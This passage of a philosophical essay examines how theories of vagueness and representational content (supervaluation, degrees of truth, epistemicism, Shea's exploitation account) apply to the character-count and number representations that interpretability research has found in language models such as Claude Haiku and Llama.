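Philosophers have several theories of vague words such as "heap". Keefe (2011), in *Phenomenal Sorites Paradoxes and Looking the Same*, argues that sorites paradoxes about appearances don't need their own solution, and the same is arguably true of sorites paradoxes about vectors. Below, "this point represents 47" means that the content of a vector near 42 would be correct if the line had 47 characters.

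Supervaluation theory counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it sharp, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable sharpenings are the intervals for criteria from 75% to 90%. "This point represents 42" is true and "this point represents 82" is false. "This point represents 47" is neither, because the interval for 75% excludes 47 and the interval for 80% includes it.

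The theory keeps some connections that seem right, such as that if the point represents 47, it also represents 46, since every sharpening that includes 47 includes 46. The sorites premise is false, because every sharpening has a last count that it includes. But the last count is 46 on one sharpening and 51 on another, so no count is definitely the last, which many people find hard to accept. The theory also depends on a list of acceptable sharpenings, and it isn't clear whether a criterion of 70% should be on the list. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that it can be unclear whether a case is borderline.

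On a degrees-of-truth theory, "this point represents 47" can be partly true. The online encyclopedia OECS traces a related idea to the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 thought questions about whether something is a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel replaced the sudden step from "heap" to "not a heap" with a smooth curve.

For the character count, the degree of truth could follow a bell-shaped curve with a height of 1 at 42 and a standard deviation of 5. "This point represents 47" would then be true to degree 0.61, and "this point represents 48" to degree 0.49. In the sorites, each step from one point to the next lowers the degree of truth by at most about 0.012, so every instance of the second premise is almost completely true. Over 400 steps, these small losses add up, and the degree of truth falls from 1 to almost 0.

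These degrees behave differently from probabilities. On a bell-shaped distribution around 42 with the same spread, a count of 47 has a probability of about 5%. If we count the characters and find exactly 47, the probability becomes 100%. The degree of truth stays at 0.61, because it measures how well the content fits a line of 47 characters, not how likely such a line is. The theory's weakness is that its degrees are so exact. If nothing makes 47 the last correct count, it's unclear what could make its degree 0.61 and not 0.58.

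According to epistemicism, which Williamson defends for ordinary words, there is a sharp boundary, but we can't know where it is. "This point represents 47" is either true or false. Graff similarly accepts that a single hair can make the difference between being bald and not bald. Epistemicists usually explain our ignorance by saying that a word's boundary depends on how millions of people use it, in ways too complicated to trace. A slight change in usage would move the boundary, so even a correct guess would be too lucky to count as knowledge.

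This explanation works less well for a network. Its developers can inspect every weight and run any text through it as often as they like. Even with more data, they would not know where the boundary is, because they lack a rule for working out a point's content from the data. An epistemicist has to hold that one such rule is correct and that nobody can find out which.

Supervaluation seems the best fit of the three because its sharpenings correspond to choices researchers have to make. It also confines disagreement to borderline values. All reasonable criteria give the same result for 42 and 82, so the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the content a matter of opinion.

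### Why vague signals might evolve

In *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, Correia and Franke set out an evolutionary puzzle about vagueness in language. Every human language is full of vague signals, even though they are demonstrably worse than precise ones for sharing information efficiently and cooperatively, so we might expect selection or rational deliberation to eliminate them.

O'Connor (2013), in *The Evolution of Vagueness*, offers a solution based on a signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends one of a few signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In a standard game, both players earn a reward if the act matches the state and nothing otherwise. In O'Connor's game, the states are ordered, like temperatures, and each has its own best act. The reward falls gradually, along a bell curve, as the act gets further from the best one, so an act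 that does well in one state also does well in similar states. There are more states than signals, so each signal has to cover several states.

The best strategies in this game are sharp. The sender divides the states into unbroken groups of nearly equal size, one for each signal, and the receiver responds with the act that suits the middle of the group. A sender who chooses at random between two signals near a border does worse. O'Connor counts this random choice as vagueness because it gives both signals borderline cases.

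Whether learners reach a sharp strategy depends on how they learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sender starts with an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and draws a ball to decide which signal to send. After a success, the sender adds balls for that signal to the urn for that state. In one example with ten states and two signals, the state is 5 and the receiver chooses act 6, which earns 4.61. The sender adds 4.61 balls (the model allows fractions) to the urn for state 5, which raises the chance of sending the same signal in that state from 50% to 85%.

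O'Connor's alternative adds generalisation. After a success in state 5, the sender also adds 2.79 balls to the urns for states 4 and 6, 0.62 to those for 3 and 7, and fewer to those further away. The receiver reinforces neighbouring acts in the same way. A success near a border therefore strengthens the same signal on both sides, so the border never becomes sharp. In the simulations, wider generalisation led to more vagueness.

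But generalisation also made learning faster, so on this account vagueness is a side effect of a useful way of learning. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, pairs who generalised widely earned 89% of the best possible reward after a million rounds, compared with 41% for pairs who didn't generalise. The advantage depended on having many states, few signals and limited time. In a game with 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisation did best after 100,000 rounds, but narrow generalisation did best after ten million.

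The model has limits, several of which O'Connor discusses. Generalisation makes vagueness inevitable, so a critic could say that the result is built in. O'Connor replies that generalisation is a well-documented feature of human and animal learning. The simulations compare only two learning rules, and a better rule might be both fast and precise. The model also lacks higher-order vagueness, because it gives an exact probability for each signal in each state. In Franke and Correia's *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (2016), signals become vague for a different reason: agents imitate one another while sometimes confusing similar states. The confusion also makes the evolving meanings more regular.

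Something similar could happen between the layers of a network. Earlier layers produce a vector and later layers act on it, and training that changes the response to a count of 42 will usually change the response to 43 too. Neighbouring counts also tend to require the same decision. If lines wrap at 50 characters, 42 and 43 require different decisions only when the next word takes up exactly eight characters.

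The comparison fails at the borders, however. O'Connor's sender transmits one signal at a time, and random choice near a border leaves the receiver with less information. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that neighbouring features overlap, and this overlap adds information about the count. O'Connor's model therefore gives a good reason to expect blurred borders when a system learns by generalising and has only a few separate signals, but a point on a continuous curve isn't much like one of those signals.

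### Numbers, ranges and distributions as labels

On a deflationary version of the vagueness view, the problem goes beyond where "about 42" stops. By Heck's principle, philosophers should classify states with objects that match a system's abilities, but numbers, ranges and distributions may all match well enough. Beck mostly describes perceptual content with sets of scenarios, but adds that a bell-shaped distribution over scenarios would also capture how recognition gradually worsens. A deflationist concludes that asking whether a vector really represents 42, 37 to 47 or a bell curve is like asking whether a temperature is really 42 degrees Celsius or 107.6 degrees Fahrenheit.

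The analogy holds only if we can translate between the labels without losing information. Suppose the count determines the width, so that a vector centred on 42 always has a width of 5. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the range and the distribution from the number 42 alone. The three labels then carry the same information, and choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience.

If the width varies between vectors with the same centre, the labels are no longer equivalent. Suppose two vectors are centred on 42, one with a spread of 2 and the other with a spread of 8. Lines wrap at 50 characters, and the next word needs three. If the later layers use the spread, they should give a line break a probability of about 0.3% in the first case and 25% in the second. Labelling both vectors "42" hides this difference. Lee similarly argues that the experiences of seeing something as crimson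 and seeing it merely as red differ in precision, and that a single point in a space of colours can't capture this difference.

A range can also include impossible values. The line with a tab has either 42 or 49 characters, but an unbroken range covering both includes counts such as 45. Lee considers a rule that every region must be in one piece, which would exclude the content "42 or 49", but doesn't commit to it. A distribution with peaks at 42 and 49 avoids the problem, but it would take causal tests on a network's later layers to find out whether the network ever behaves as such a distribution predicts.

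We have more reason to accept a label as a description of the state if it predicts behaviour the others miss, so the deflationary reading is mistaken if it treats every label as equally good. But better predictions don't remove all of the vagueness. With a three-character word, a distribution with a spread of 5 gives a 13.6% chance of a break, and one with a spread of 5.1 gives 14.0%. If the network's behaviour is a little irregular, both distributions may fit it equally well, as may many similar ones.

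Deflationism also has a problem that is easy to miss in the comparison with temperature. Whether a thermometer is right does not depend on the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but whether a vector is right about a line of 44 characters does depend on whether its content is labeled "exactly 42" or "37 to 47". A deflationist who thinks both labels are acceptable has to say that there is no fact about whether the network has made a mistake about that line, although it would clearly be mistaken about a line of 80 characters.

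## What counts as noise in a deterministic network

Much of the argument so far relies on a scatter of about 5 characters around each count, which sets the width of the range from 37 to 47 and of the bell curve around 42. In an animal's brain, such scatter comes partly from neurons that fire somewhat at random. A trained language model has no random step between the text and the activation vector, so its scatter must have another source.

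### Rounding

Computer arithmetic is a small exception to this determinism. Computers store activations with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the resulting variation to servers that process users' requests in batches, because the batch size affects the order of the additions. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the additions independent of the batch, all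 1,000 answers were the same.

Rounding is noise in the strictest sense, because the vector changes while the whole text stays the same. It matters mainly when two options are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of a model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. Such flips can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

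Rounding usually disturbs a single vector very little, though. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats and found that the results correlated at .9999 or better. If rounding disturbed a character count between 1 and 150 to that degree, the typical error would be about 0.6 characters, far too small to explain a scatter of 5.

### Features that share dimensions

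A language model represents far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and it means one feature can disturb another. If the direction for "this is a court ruling" isn't quite at right angles to the count curve, the vector for 42 characters will lie in a slightly different place in a ruling than in an email.

Researchers usually treat this interference as noise, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can also carry information. They trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, and then to reconstruct the lists. Apart from a constant, and before a final step that replaces negative values with zero, the network's reconstruction of word i is

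‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ,

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the word's direction in the compressed space, and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures how much two directions overlap. The sum runs over all the other words, and it is the interference. If words occurred rarely and independently, the interference would have nothing to do with whether word i was present. The network would do best to keep the overlaps small and cut off what remained. But words in real text are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, and the network gives them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helps it to reconstruct "Christmas".

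In an extreme case, most of the signal is interference. Suppose the presence of 10,000 words varies along only 1,000 independent directions, and a purely linear network has 1,000 dimensions. The network can then reconstruct every word perfectly. The values of ‖wᵢ‖² add up to 1,000, or 0.1 per word on average. A typical word's own direction therefore supplies a tenth of its reconstructed value, after subtracting the averages, and the other words supply the rest.

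The number of dimensions also affects how a network arranges features. Prieto and colleagues gave a network twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, like the months. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs so that the final step could remove the interference. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that share dimensions only to save space from those that share them because they are related in the data.

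Interference in the character count could be helpful, even though it is noise as defined here. Suppose source code tends to have shorter lines than prose, and a feature for source code pushes the vector slightly towards low counts. This push is noise because it moves the vector while the count stays the same. Yet it could make the estimate more accurate on average, because an uncertain count in source code is more likely to be low.

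### Is lawful variation noise?

Most of the scatter probably comes from differences between texts, which cause errors that aren't random. For example, if Haiku's correction for tokens of unusual length is incomplete, a line of unusually short words will look too long, by an amount that depends on the words. Gurnee and colleagues also found particular character sequences that disturb the count, which they call visual illusions.

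Such variation is sometimes further content rather than noise, so that the vector represents both the count and something about the words. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, and if word length shifts it in a direction separate from the count curve, later layers can read the two quantities separately. But if the shift is along the count curve, so that a line of 42 characters produces the vector that is usual for 45, nothing in the six-dimensional projection distinguishes it from an ordinary line of 45. The words can cause such a shift in a lawful way without the shift representing anything about them, just as a bathroom scale on a thick carpet may give predictably wrong readings without representing the carpet.

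A better test for noise than lawfulness is whether later layers can separate the shift from a change in the character count. Every difference between two vectors in a deterministic network is lawful, even rounding, given the hardware and the batch size. Suppose the total scatter is 5 characters, and that the kind of text (code, prose or court rulings) causes shifts with a standard deviation of 3. The scatter within any one kind of text is then 4, because 5² − 3² = 4². A later layer that detects the kind of text and corrects for it reduces the scatter from 5 to 4. If we hold the whole text fixed, the scatter is zero.

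A figure for noise therefore depends on which part of the vector we look at and which texts we compare. This is a problem for anyone who uses scatter to set the width of a range or a distribution, since a different collection of texts might turn "37 to 47" into "38 to 46". Defenders of those views can reply that the network and its training settle both choices, because later layers respond only to some directions in the vector and training supplied one particular mixture of texts. The relevant noise would then be the scatter across the training texts, along the directions that later layers respond to, after any correction those layers make. That definition seems reasonable, but the figure of 5 characters instead measures the error of researchers' probes on prose that Gurnee's team had rewrapped at many widths.

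### Near misses and flipped digits

The pattern of errors that noise causes can also be evidence about the vehicles. Beck takes Weber's law as a sign of analog vehicles, because noise in them causes errors close to the correct value, while random flips of binary digits would scatter the errors. But Beck calls this argument non-demonstrative, since digital vehicles could also produce Weber's law if the noise were tailored to do so, though Beck thinks any such account would have to be ad hoc.

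Ordinary computer arithmetic suggests that a system whose errors grow with the size of the number doesn't have to be analog. Rounding to three significant digits turns 1253.4 into 1250 and 12,534 into 12,500, so a number ten times as large has an error ten times as large. Engineers chose this digital format because it can store both very large and very small numbers, not to imitate perception. Gallistel's proposed format for numbers in the brain, with a significand and an exponent, could behave the same way. Rounding removes only the least significant digits, whereas the random flips in Beck's example affect all digits equally. So near misses are evidence for analog vehicles only if we also assume something about how the noise acts.

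The errors in Haiku's character count are mostly small. The probes' root mean squared error is 5 characters, so at most 1% of their answers can be off by 50 or more, because 50-character errors in 1% of cases would account for all of it (0.01 × 50² = 5²). The small errors and the curve, which places neighbouring counts close together, make an analog vehicle likely.

### Digits and waves

Models make a different kind of error with numbers written in the text. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the right answer is 833, a model like this is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

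The model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. Weber's law predicts many mistakes when the units differ and few when the hundreds differ. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds.

Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit to find out how the model stores numbers. Each probe maps a vector to a point on a circle, with the ten digits spaced evenly around it. Reading the digits one at a time recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Reading the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then changed the vector in Llama to move one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model's output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases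 and close to it in about half. A comparable intervention on the number's overall size was exactly right in less than 1% of cases.

Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number as separate digits protects it against small errors. If the model stores 120 as one magnitude, a 1% error can turn it into 121, but a 1% error in each digit is too small to change any digit. Storing digits separately therefore reverses the risk in Beck's example. Small disturbances leave the number unchanged, but one large enough to change a digit may change the number by hundreds.

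The representation of each digit is still partly analog. On each circle, 3 lies next to 4, and 9 lies next to 0, so a disturbance is more likely to turn a 3 into a 4 than into an 8. Some results close to the intended number had a digit off by one. The near misses that Beck associates with analog vehicles therefore seem to occur within each digit, even though the errors in the number as a whole are scattered. Levy and Geva also allow that the models may represent the same numbers in other ways.

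One such representation uses waves. In a simplified version, the first wave repeats every 10 numbers and the second every 100. From 42 to 43, the first wave advances by 36 degrees and the second by 3.6. From 42 to 52, the first wave returns to the same point, but the second advances by 36 degrees. The first wave separates neighbours, and the second shows which group of ten the number belongs to.

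In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from many waves and applied it to the vectors that models first assign to the tokens for 0 to 999. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and for most of them the probe almost perfectly identified numbers it had not seen in training. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors show little sign of waves. It still gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a model can add accurately without them.

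A token starts with the same vector in every text, so these initial vectors have no scatter, but they can still be in the wrong place. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues moved those four vectors to fit the pattern of the others, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. So the original errors were partly due to a fixed bias, which averaging over many texts would not remove.

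Context adds scatter to vectors in later layers, but little of it affects the number they represent. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested wave probes on numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. The probes usually identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, although they did worse in some first and last layers. Moving vectors towards the wave pattern for the right answer also corrected up to 30% of the models' mistakes in multiplication and up to 42% in division.

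Much of the apparent noise in earlier studies of how models represent numbers came from the linear probes the researchers used. The probes got many numbers wrong, which led the researchers to suspect that the models represented numbers imprecisely. Some of the 5-character error measured in Haiku may also come from the probe, although a probe with 150 separate answers assumes less about the shape of the curve than one that fits a straight line.

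A better probe may not find an exact character count, though, because the model has to work out the length of a line, whereas the token for "42" specifies the number. A person who reads "42" knows the number exactly, but can only estimate it from a glance at 42 dots. A model could likewise represent written numbers exactly and character counts roughly.

### Logarithmic distances

Digits and waves may be only part of how models represent written numbers. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five carrier sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and ran them through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At every layer, Cacioli averaged the five vectors for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. Cacioli did the same for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

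If the distances are logarithmic, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. Cacioli ranked the pairs by the distance between their averages and compared this with the ranking that a logarithmic scale predicts. Across the two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 later layers, the correlations ranged from .68 to .96. For numbers in Llama, they were .93 to .96, compared with .51 to .69 for a linear scale. Linear distances never gave the best fit. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, also had logarithmic distances, but with somewhat lower correlations. (The same study found that logarithmic distances did not guarantee good comparisons of magnitude, and that changing the vectors had more effect in early layers, where the pattern was weaker.)

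Cacioli also compared how much of the variation in distances is explained by a number's logarithm and by how many digits it has. The logarithm accounted for 55% to 63% and the number of digits for 8% to 15%, so Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary. This is weak evidence against Levy and Geva, because Cacioli measured the number of digits rather than the value of each digit, and 41 and 47 differ only in the value of a digit. Above 15, all of Cacioli's test numbers end in zero, so a wave that repeats every 10 numbers would be at the same point in its cycle for nearly all of them. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if simpler curves fitted badly, which they didn't, so the study never tested for them.

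A small part of the vector can also be very precise. Waves that contribute little to the distances could still identify a number exactly if little else disturbs them. Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed roughly logarithmically, not that the models store a number's logarithm as a single quantity.

### Spread across sentences

The averages show where each number lies but not how much its vectors vary. To measure this variation, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) went back to the five carrier sentences for each number in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama, which had no instruction training. Cacioli fitted the spread of the five vectors to a power of the number, n^α, and took scalar variability to predict α = +1, which would make the vectors for 1,000 a hundred times as spread out as those for 10.

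The exponent was instead slightly negative in all three models and all 16 layers. For the full vectors, it averaged between −0.03 and −0.05. After Cacioli removed each sentence's average effect, it was between −0.005 and −0.009, which means the spread barely changed with magnitude. The spread fell more steeply along the magnitude axis, the direction in which the averages for the 26 numbers differ most, with exponents of −0.189 for Llama-Instruct, −0.210 for Mistral and −0.085 for base Llama. With an exponent of −0.189, the spread at 1,000 is about 27% of the spread at 1.

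The spread also correlated with how often each number occurs in ordinary text (.83 to .85). Cacioli suggests that common numbers have more spread because they occur in more varied contexts. Every number in the experiment appeared in the same five sentences, so this explanation only holds if training made the vectors for common numbers more sensitive to context. Small numbers are also more common than large ones, so the effects of frequency and magnitude are hard to separate with only 26 numbers.

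If Cacioli's explanation is right, some of this spread may not be noise. The vector for 2 might vary more than the vector for 700 because "2" has more uses, such as counting things, numbering a list or giving a score, and the vector represents how "2" is used in the sentence. Cacioli calls the spread a proxy for variability and not a direct measure of random noise. Five sentences per number also give only a rough estimate of the spread, although the exponent was negative so consistently that its sign is fairly secure.

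### Slope divided by noise

A more basic problem is that +1 may be the wrong prediction. How well a system can tell 100 from 101 depends on how far apart their vehicles are as well as on how much the vehicles scatter. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, combine the two in a measure that we can call local resolution:

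local resolution at n = |μ′(n)| / σ(n).

Here μ(n) is the average internal response to n, μ′(n) is its slope (how much that average changes when n rises by one), and σ(n) is the standard deviation of the response. One divided by the local resolution gives the typical error in units of n.

Weber's law requires this error to grow in proportion to n. Zhou and colleagues show that very different systems can meet this requirement. On a linear scale, the slope is constant, so the noise has to grow in proportion to n. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is proportional to 1/n, so the noise has to stay constant. In their third example, neurons fire at random and the noise grows with the square root of the average response. Measurements of what people can tell apart therefore can't determine which kind of scale the brain uses. Beck makes the same point about linear and logarithmic scales in a footnote.

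Scalar variability in animals describes the error in their estimates, measured in number units. To compare it with Cacioli's result, we have to convert the spread along the magnitude axis into the same units. Suppose the axis is logarithmic.

1. The average position of n on the axis is k log n, so the slope is k/n.
2. The spread along the axis is c × n^α.
3. The typical error in number units is the spread divided by the slope, which is (c/k) × n^(1+α).

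If α is 0, the error grows in proportion to n, as scalar variability requires. If α were +1, the error would grow with the square of n and would be 10,000 times as large at 1,000 as at 10. Llama-Instruct's exponent is −0.189, so its error grows roughly as n^0.81 and is about 42 times as large at 1,000 as at 10, compared with the 100 times that Weber's law predicts.

Cacioli's paper calls the measure a variance in the description of the method but a standard deviation in the table of results. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so if the published exponents describe variances, we have to halve them before the conversion.

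| Model | Published exponent | Growth of error if it describes a standard deviation | Growth of error if it describes a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.189 | n^0.81 | n^0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.210 | n^0.79 | n^0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | −0.085 | n^0.92 | n^0.96 |

It is probably a standard deviation, as it is labelled in the table of results. Later in the paper, the exponents for the same axis run from −0.17 to −0.42. These are twice the published values for base Llama and Mistral, as we would expect if the later figures describe variances. Whether the published values describe a standard deviation or a variance, the error in number units grows somewhat more slowly than Weber's law predicts.

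So Cacioli's conclusion that these models have the opposite of scalar variability holds for distances in activation space, but probably not for errors in number. The relative error in number does shrink as numbers get larger. With the exponent for Llama-Instruct, an error of 10% at 10 becomes about 4% at 1,000. This departs from scalar variability, but by much less than you would expect from the gap between −0.19 and +1.

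This conversion depends on the axis being logarithmic, which the evidence supports only roughly. Distances between whole vectors closely fit a logarithmic scale, but for the axis itself, Cacioli required only a correlation above .80 between position and the logarithm of the number. A curve with a different slope could meet that standard. If the axis were linear, an exponent of −0.19 would mean that larger numbers had smaller errors. Researchers could avoid the assumption by measuring the slope near each number and dividing it by the spread there. Cacioli's earlier study reports a measure of "precision", defined as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring averages. This measure leaves out noise, and it falls as the averages move apart, even though greater separation makes numbers easier to distinguish.

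Local resolution also provides a test of whether the character count follows Weber's law, under which error grows in proportion to the count. The slope is the distance along the curve from one count to the next, and the noise is the scatter along the curve. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, high counts are closer together on the curve. If the scatter were constant, this crowding would make the error for counts 91 to 100 only a little more than double the error for the lowest ten. The count could follow Weber's law only if the scatter also grew roughly tenfold.

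## What the rest of the network reads from a point

The later layers of a network may have lower local resolution than a researcher's probe, because each later component reads only some directions of the vector. If content depends on what those components can use, we can't determine what a point near 42 stands for by measuring the vector alone.

### Exploitation as a test of content

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes this principle precise. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves some relation, so that related vehicles go with related things in the world. Shea calls it exploitable if later processing responds systematically to the relation between the vehicles, and if the matching relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. It fixes content only if it also helps explain how the system succeeds at those tasks. In a rat's hippocampus, for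 example, cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and the rat can use these links to plan a short route. Some mapping would also match any slight differences in the cells' colour to places, but it would not be exploitable, because nothing in the brain responds to a cell's colour.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, turns the principle into two tests. One is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the structure inside the network. The other is whether the network's success depends on how closely that structure matches the proposed target. The character count largely avoids critics' doubt that a model trained only on text can represent cities or colours, because the length of a line is a fact about text. But the curve could instead represent the token count, since lines with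 more characters usually have more tokens, and a curve ordered by characters is also roughly ordered by tokens. Williams suggests changing how well the internal structure matches each candidate and seeing which change affects success more. Haiku's corrections for long and short tokens already suggest that changing the match to the character count would have the larger effect.

Probes can't show what the rest of the network reads from a point, because researchers choose what a probe is trained to detect. Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes without tracing the model's computation, and made little progress. They say that, in hindsight, their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of token position and line width.

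Exploitation doesn't determine how precise a content is, so there is good reason not to rely on it too heavily. Karen Neander and Shea both care about use, but they disagree about precision in the case of a frog that snaps at flies but can't tell a fly from any other small dark moving thing. Neander holds that simple states like the frog's represent only what the animal can discriminate. Shea replies that catching flies explains the frog's success, so the state represents a fly, however crudely the frog detects it. Neander's principle would favour ranges for the character count, while Shea's leaves room for exact values, because only the exact count explains why a line break was right.

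Shea adds the softer constraint that two states should generally have different contents if they affect later processing differently. This counts against reading the points for 42 and 43 as both meaning "a fairly long line", but not against giving them two overlapping ranges.

The way a system uses its states also leaves some freedom in how we label them as a whole. In one of Shea's examples, a monkey's brain state might represent that most of the dots on a screen are red, or that the screen's colour is predominantly red. Another state, which represents what will earn a reward, has the same ambiguity. Either reading works if we apply it to both states, but mixing them gives a poor explanation. Adding one to every character count and every line width is another relabelling that works only if applied throughout.

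Artiga (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that it is unclear whether the concept of structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the theoretical role that recent authors give it. But the causal evidence below doesn't depend on that concept. It shows which changes to a vector alter the model's behaviour, and any theory of content has to accommodate that.

### From the count to the line break

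The evidence that Haiku uses the count comes in three stages.

The count comes first. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count in the prompt about aluminum, where the line has reached 42 characters. If μₙ is the average vector for a count of n, they replaced the vector x with

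x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

for a range of counts c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, and made a matching change at the previous token, which also carries a count that the later layers use. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This passes Williams's test of causal sensitivity, but it is compatible with all four views, since the swap might move an exact value, a range, a bell curve or an "about 42". The swap also preserves the difference between x and μ₄₂, and with it whatever was unusual about this particular vector. The experiment therefore varies the best estimate and provides little evidence about whether anything in the vector works as a width.

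Next, the model uses attention heads to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. A head multiplies the vector at the current token by one matrix and the vectors at earlier tokens by another, then copies information from the earlier tokens whose results best match the current token's. Before these multiplications, the directions for counts and line widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, in what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the direction for a count lines up almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, and can do so for any line width.

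This bears on whether the shape of the curve matters. Shea points out that honeybee dances vary systematically with the direction of nectar, but that a bee following a dance exploits only the correlation between that dance and a place, without comparing it to other dances. A boundary head does compare two vectors, and how well they match depends on how far along its curve each one lies. So Haiku does seem to exploit a relation between vehicles, though between a count and a line width rather than between two counts.

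A single boundary head can't distinguish every distance from the end of the line, because its response peaks at a particular distance and falls off on either side. Head 0 in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most from 0 to 10 characters remaining and from 15 to 20. Head 1's output changes most from 10 to 20, and head 2's from 5 to 15. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the three forms a curve in two dimensions, with its points evenly spaced. Replacing the position on this second curve also changes whether the model breaks the line.

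The last stage compares the space remaining on the line with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The line should break when the next word needs more characters than remain, and this arrangement lets a single flat boundary separate those cases from the ones where the word fits. Given one place in real text where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. Haiku also has late features that are active when a word would overrun the line, and others that are active when a word only just fits and that make a break less likely.

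### One vector, several resolutions

These consumers need different amounts of precision. A single boundary head only has to respond near the end of the line. Together, the heads have to separate neighbouring values over the last stretch of the line. The final comparison sometimes needs the exact number, as it can with "aluminum". In the middle of a long line, almost any estimate is precise enough.

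They also get different amounts of precision from the same vector. If a consumer reads the vector only along a direction u, its local resolution at a count of n is

|u·γ′(n)| / σᵤ(n),

where γ′(n) is the step along the curve from one count to the next, and σᵤ(n) is the scatter of the vectors along u. Imagine, for simplicity, that the counts lie on a circle. A consumer that reads only the horizontal coordinate can separate neighbouring counts well at the top of the circle, where the curve runs horizontally. At the far right the curve runs vertically, and there the same consumer can hardly separate them at all. It also can't tell a point on the upper half from the point directly below it. A second consumer that reads the vertical coordinate is good where the other is bad. The boundary heads compensate for one another in much the same way.

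So one point can have different precision for different consumers, but it is less clear that it has different content for each. If head 0 alone fixed the content, then on lines that wrap at 50, the vector for 45 would mean something like "33 or 45", because head 0 responds similarly when 17 or 5 characters remain. That is an implausible content for the count, and the two counts affect the final decision differently.

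Shea allows that one vehicle can have two contents. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that drives the animal forward also switches off a reflex that would otherwise resist the movement, so it is both a command to move and a report of moving. But when several processes use one state for the same kind of information, Shea prefers a single content. In the number sense, for example, the brain seems to use one register for numbers of dots, tones and flashes, and to record the kind of item separately. Reading the register simply as a number explains how people can compare the number of dots with the number of tones. Shea also drops the requirement, common in earlier theories, that each representation has one consumer, because brains have too many branches and loops for that. Haiku has sets of boundary heads in several layers, so the one-consumer requirement is a problem there too.

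If the whole mechanism fixes the content, as Shea holds, the precision available to each head is just a fact about that head.

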